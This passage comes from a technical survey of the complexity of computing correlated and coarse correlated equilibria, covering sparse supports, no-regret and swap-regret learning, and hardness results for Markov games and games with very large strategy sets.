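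The ellipsoid method fails here because the dual constraints now include the total payoff. Even when all the weights are zero, finding a violated constraint means finding a joint action whose total payoff exceeds a given threshold, and averaging over a product distribution does not help find one. The exceptions are anonymous games, where only the number of players choosing each action matters, and graphical games of bounded treewidth, both of which allow a fast search over joint actions.

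Finding the *shortest* list is hard too, even in two-player zero-sum games, where linear programming solves most other problems. Babichenko and colleagues start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the sets in a collection of three-element sets cover every element exactly once. In their game, player 1 picks a set, player 2 picks an element, and player 1 wins if the set contains the element. An optimal strategy for player 1 must cover every element, since player 2 could otherwise pick an uncovered element and win for certain. With q elements, the strategy therefore needs at least q/3 sets, and exactly q/3 are enough only if an exact cover exists.

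This extends to CE through Forges's theorem, which states that in a zero-sum game, conditional on any recommendation to one player, the opponent's actions follow an optimal strategy. If the players' sparsest optimal strategies use r₁ and r₂ actions, the smallest exact CE has r₁r₂ joint actions. Conditioning this CE on a single recommendation gives one of the sparsest optimal strategies, so finding the smallest CE is also NP-hard.

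### Learning a coarse correlated equilibrium

Repeated play offers a simpler way to compute approximate equilibria. Suppose that in each of T rounds, every player chooses a mixed strategy and then learns the expected payoff of each of their actions. A player's regret is the average payoff of the best fixed action over the T rounds minus the player's own average payoff. A mediator then picks one of the rounds uniformly at random and has everyone randomize independently as they did in that round. The most a player can gain by switching to a fixed action is exactly their regret, so if everyone's regret is at most ε, this mixture of T product distributions is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium (ε-CCE).

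Multiplicative weights is a standard method with low regret. Each player gives action j the weight e^(ηUⱼ), where Uⱼ is what j would have earned so far, and plays actions in proportion to their weights. If p is the player's expected payoff in a round, the lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality shows that the sum of the weights grows by a factor of at most e^(ηp + η²/8). The sum starts at m and ends no lower than the weight of the best action. Taking logarithms, we find that the average regret is at most

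ln(m)/(ηT) + η/8,

which is √(ln(m)/(2T)) for the best choice of η. So T = ln(m)/(2ε²) rounds are enough.

This bound does not depend on the number of players, so if each player has two actions, 35 rounds always give a 0.1-CCE. The output is a mixture of 35 product distributions. A 0.1-Nash equilibrium would be a single product distribution, but finding one is PPAD-hard even in graphical games. A list of *joint actions*, however, cannot have constant length in every game, because the lower bound in *Bolzano* grows with log n.

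When the number of players is fixed, newer methods are even faster. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games*, cite a variant of multiplicative weights whose total regret over T rounds grows like log(m)·log⁴(T), so the number of rounds needed is close to log(m)/ε.

Sampling converts these mixtures into lists of joint actions. Babichenko and colleagues compute an exact equilibrium, draw somewhat more than 2 ln(2mn)/ε² joint actions from it, check whether they form an ε-CCE, and draw again if not. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/2, so a list of logarithmic length not only exists but is also easy to compute. For a hundred players with two actions each and ε = 0.1, the list has 1,199 joint actions.

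### Learning a correlated equilibrium

For an ε-CE, the players need low *swap regret*, which compares their payoffs with those of the best swap function. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to achieve this with m copies of a low-regret method, where copy j learns what to play in place of action j. In each round, the player combines the copies' outputs into a mixed strategy that stays the same when every action j is replaced by copy j's output. The ellipsoid method uses the same balance of flows to refute dual candidates. The swap regret is then the sum of the copies' regrets, and with multiplicative weights it falls to ε after m·ln(m)/(2ε²) rounds, m times as many as for a CCE.

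In 2023, two groups showed that the factor m is unnecessary when ε is constant. Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein, and independently Yuval Dagan, Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich, found algorithms whose number of rounds is log m raised to a power of about 1/ε. Both groups run a low-regret method at several speeds at once.

Let B be the number of updates the method needs to bring its regret down to δ, and run K learners.

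1. Learner 1 updates every round, learner 2 every B rounds, learner 3 every B² rounds, and so on. Each learner starts afresh after B updates. In every round, the player picks one of the K learners at random and follows its current strategy.
2. Between two updates, a learner's strategy does not change. Whatever swap function is applied to it, the result earns no more over that period than the best fixed action.
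3. The next faster learner completes exactly one run of B updates in the same period, so the best fixed action beats it by at most δ.
4. Swapping the actions of any learner therefore earns at most δ more than the next faster learner earns without swapping. When we add up the gains of all the learners, the payoffs cancel in pairs, and only the K − 1 errors and a remainder of at most 1 are left.

The average gain from swapping is at most δ + 1/K after B^K rounds. With a million actions and ε = 0.1, the bound is smallest at K = 12, where it is about 10^53 rounds, compared with 691 million for Blum and Mansour's method. At this accuracy, the new method is faster only when each player has more than about 10^61 actions, roughly the number of ways to make a little over 200 yes-or-no decisions.

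#### Few joint actions, without a Nash equilibrium

Babichenko and colleagues could compute an ε-CE supported on the order of (m log m + log n)/ε² joint actions by sampling from an exact CE. They also proved that far fewer joint actions are enough, but that proof starts from a sparse approximate Nash equilibrium, and they left open how to compute a suitable starting point. The algorithms from 2023 provide one for constant ε.

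Suppose we run the learners for all players and replace each strategy a learner held with a list of actions sampled from it. By the sampling estimate for many players, lists of order log(mnT)/ε² change every relevant payoff in every round only slightly, with high probability. The argument with the different speeds still works because it depends only on how each learner's payoff compares with that of the best fixed action. Over the whole run, each player uses a number of actions that is at most a power of log m and log n. Few swap functions then matter, and a second round of sampling produces an ε-CE on a list of joint actions whose length is also such a power.

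This takes polynomial time for constant ε if the expected payoffs are easy to compute. It also proves, without using Nash's theorem, that short lists exist. Babichenko's 2019 survey had no such proof. However, the lists are longer, because the exponent of log m is about 1/ε, while the proof from Nash equilibrium gives log² m for a fixed number of players.

### A limit on the number of products

A CE or CCE that is a single product distribution is a Nash equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard to find. With two players, any distribution is a mixture of at most m product distributions, one for each of player 1's m actions, so linear programming can find the best CE or CCE when m terms are allowed. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024) studies mixtures with between 1 and m terms.

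They show that, for every constant δ > 0, it is NP-hard to find a CCE with at most m^(1−δ) terms whose total payoff is close to the best possible with that many terms. This holds when the equilibrium error and the shortfall in total payoff are both at most m^(−c) for some constant c. So unless P = NP, the linear program's limit of m terms is nearly the lowest a fast algorithm can achieve.

The proof uses the problem of finding a large clique in a graph. In the game before rescaling, each player can name a vertex or try to catch one. If both name vertices that are linked or equal, each gets 1/2, plus a tiny bonus if the vertices are equal. A player who tries to catch the vertex the opponent names takes k/2 from the opponent. In a CCE with a high total payoff, neither player can name any vertex with probability much above 1/k, because the other would then gain by always trying to catch it.

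With k terms, a mediator can satisfy this in any graph by picking one of k vertices and having both players name it. With T < k terms, at least one product must spread over about k/T vertices. The players randomize independently within a product, so the total payoff stays high only if nearly all these vertices are linked to each other. A good mixture therefore reveals a clique of about k/T vertices, and finding even a rough approximation to the largest clique is NP-hard.

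The evidence of hardness is weaker for constant error. If finding a planted clique takes quasi-polynomial time, then so does finding a CCE with a constant number of terms and nearly the best total payoff, when the error is a small enough constant that depends on the number of terms. All these results require a high total payoff. Without that requirement, Anagnostides and colleagues knew of no hardness result for one-shot games given by payoff tables, even for two terms.

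*Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games* drops the requirement of high payoffs, but considers CE instead of CCE and covers only a restricted class of algorithms. These algorithms solve a convex relaxation from the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a series of increasingly large programs. They must then turn its solution into an equilibrium, using the game only to check whether a candidate is correct. The proof constructs many games that share one solution of the relaxation, but no two of them share an approximate equilibrium of the required form, so each wrong guess rules out at most one game.

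For uniform mixtures of log m products and an error of (log m)^(−c), such an algorithm needs either a relaxation of degree about log(m)/log log m, which takes nearly quasi-polynomial time, or m^(Ω(log m)) guesses. The requirements are higher for m^(1−o(1)) products and an error of m^(−c). These lower bounds suggest that known learning methods are close to the best possible, but they are weaker evidence than NP-hardness, because an algorithm outside the class could read the payoffs directly.

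### Games with several stages

In a Markov game, players move through a series of states, and their actions determine both their payoffs and the next state. Dylan Foster, Noah Golowich and Sham Kakade showed in 2023 that limiting the number of product policies makes even a CCE hard to find in these games. Unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a CCE that mixes polynomially many product policies when the allowed error is an inverse power of the game's size, even for a small constant number of players. Both policies and deviations may depend on the whole history of play.

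The construction repeats a hard two-player game many times and adds a third player. In each round, this player names one of the others and an action, and profits if that action would have earned the named player more than the one they played. Suppose the mediator has drawn one of T product policies. The third player doesn't know which one, but can weigh all T by how well they have predicted the play so far. The total prediction error is then of order log T. If the game has many more than log T rounds, the third player soon predicts almost as well as someone who knows the draw.

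Once the product policy and the history are known, the players' actions in a round are independent. The third player can profit unless these actions are close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game in some round, so a sparse CCE could be used to find a Nash equilibrium. Independent learners who each choose a policy before every repetition of the game produce this kind of mixture of product policies, so under the same assumption they cannot all reach low regret in polynomial time.

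Farina and colleagues note that, without the limit on the number of products, working backwards from the last stage finds a CCE in polynomial time. This produces a table with one distribution over joint actions for each state and stage. Writing the table as a mixture of products may take an enormous number of them. If two drivers meet at the same crossing 100 times and a new coin toss sets the traffic light each time, there are 2^100 possible sequences of signals, and each needs its own product.

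#### Recommendations for the whole game in advance

Working backwards can fail if players learn their entire plan at the start. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that, after rescaling, extends the restaurant game. Alice can first choose to stay at home for a payoff of 5/8. If she goes out, a mediator tosses a coin and sends both friends to either the Italian restaurant, where she gets 1, or the Thai one, where she gets 1/2. She expects 3/4 from going out, so she should go. But if she learns at the start that her plan ends at the Thai restaurant, she will stay at home.

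The remedy is to choose, in each state, an equilibrium in which a player expects the same payoff from obeying every recommendation. Knowing the plan for later states then gives the player no reason to change an earlier choice. The algorithm tries every combination of the players' expected payoffs on a fine grid, and the other conditions are linear once these payoffs are fixed. With n players, S states, H stages and at most m actions per player in each state, the running time is S(mH/ε)^(O(n)), which is polynomial for a fixed number of players.

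The requirement of equal payoffs is not linear by itself, because it multiplies two unknowns, the expected payoff and the probability of a recommendation. This condition alone makes the problem hard when there are too many players to try every combination. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a CE with equal payoffs is PPAD-hard for a constant error in many-player games where each player has two actions and payoffs add up over pairs of players, although an ordinary CE of the same games is easy to find. For two players, the problem is PPAD-hard when the error is exponentially small.

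Their hardness results for Markov games assume that the mediator draws the recommendations for different states independently. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two stages, both for many players with an error of order 1/n and for three players with an exponentially small error.

### When the strategies are too numerous to list

The ellipsoid method also requires each player to have few actions, because the dual problem has an unknown for every pair of a player's actions. In poker and other games played on a tree, a pure strategy specifies what to do in every situation, so the number of strategies is exponential in the size of the tree. The learning algorithms from 2023 still work for constant ε, because the number of rounds depends only on the logarithm of the number of strategies.

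These learning algorithms cannot be improved to work for much smaller errors. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that in some tree games any learner needs exponentially many rounds to bring its swap regret below an error that shrinks like a power of 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates that describe a strategy. This holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power and the opponent's moves are fixed in advance. The result doesn't rule out algorithms that compute a CE in some other way, and whether a fast one exists for tree games is still open.

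For some other games with very large strategy sets, there is direct evidence that no fast algorithm exists. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two players each pick a point in a d-dimensional cube. Player 1 picks x and wants it to be close to player 2's point y. Player 2 wants y to be close to f(x), where f is a given continuous map from the cube to itself.

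In an exact CE, each recommended x is the average of the y's that can accompany it, and each recommended y is the average of f(x) over the x's that can accompany it. Each recommended x is therefore a weighted average of images under f of recommended points. A set of points with this property is called a fixed set. If a fixed set has only one point, that point is a fixed point of f, which is PPAD-hard to find even approximately.

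Larger fixed sets can be easy to find. Applying f repeatedly from any starting point gives a sequence in which every point except the first is the image of the one before, so about 1/ε points form a fixed set with error ε. The problem becomes hard only if the error must be much smaller than one over the number of points allowed.

To show this, the proof combines several slower versions of f. Each moves a point only a fraction α of the way to its image, and the values of α are very different. A list of K points must form a fixed set for all the versions at once, with the same weights. Repeated averaging with these weights spreads probability over more and more points, but the entropy of a distribution over K points is at most ln K. With enough versions, of order log K, the entropy must barely increase at one of them. The points averaged there lie close together, and at least one is nearly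 a fixed point of f. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra contributed this argument, which the researchers then simplified.

As a result, for every constant C there is a constant c such that finding a d^(−c)-CE on at most d^C joint strategies is PPAD-hard. Unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time, this rules out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d and log(1/ε), like that of the ellipsoid method. It does not rule out one whose running time grows like a power of 1/ε, since such an algorithm could use more joint strategies as ε shrinks.

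The same kind of limit applies when the strategy sets are polytopes described by linear inequalities and each payoff is linear in each player's strategy. For a constant number of players, finding a CE on a list of any fixed polynomial length is PPAD-hard for exponentially small errors. Under the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, for which OpenAI announced a proof in September 2026, it is PPAD-hard even for errors that shrink like a power of 1/N, where N is the length of the game's description. But polynomial-time algorithms exist for these games too if players may deviate only by applying linear maps to their recommended strategies.
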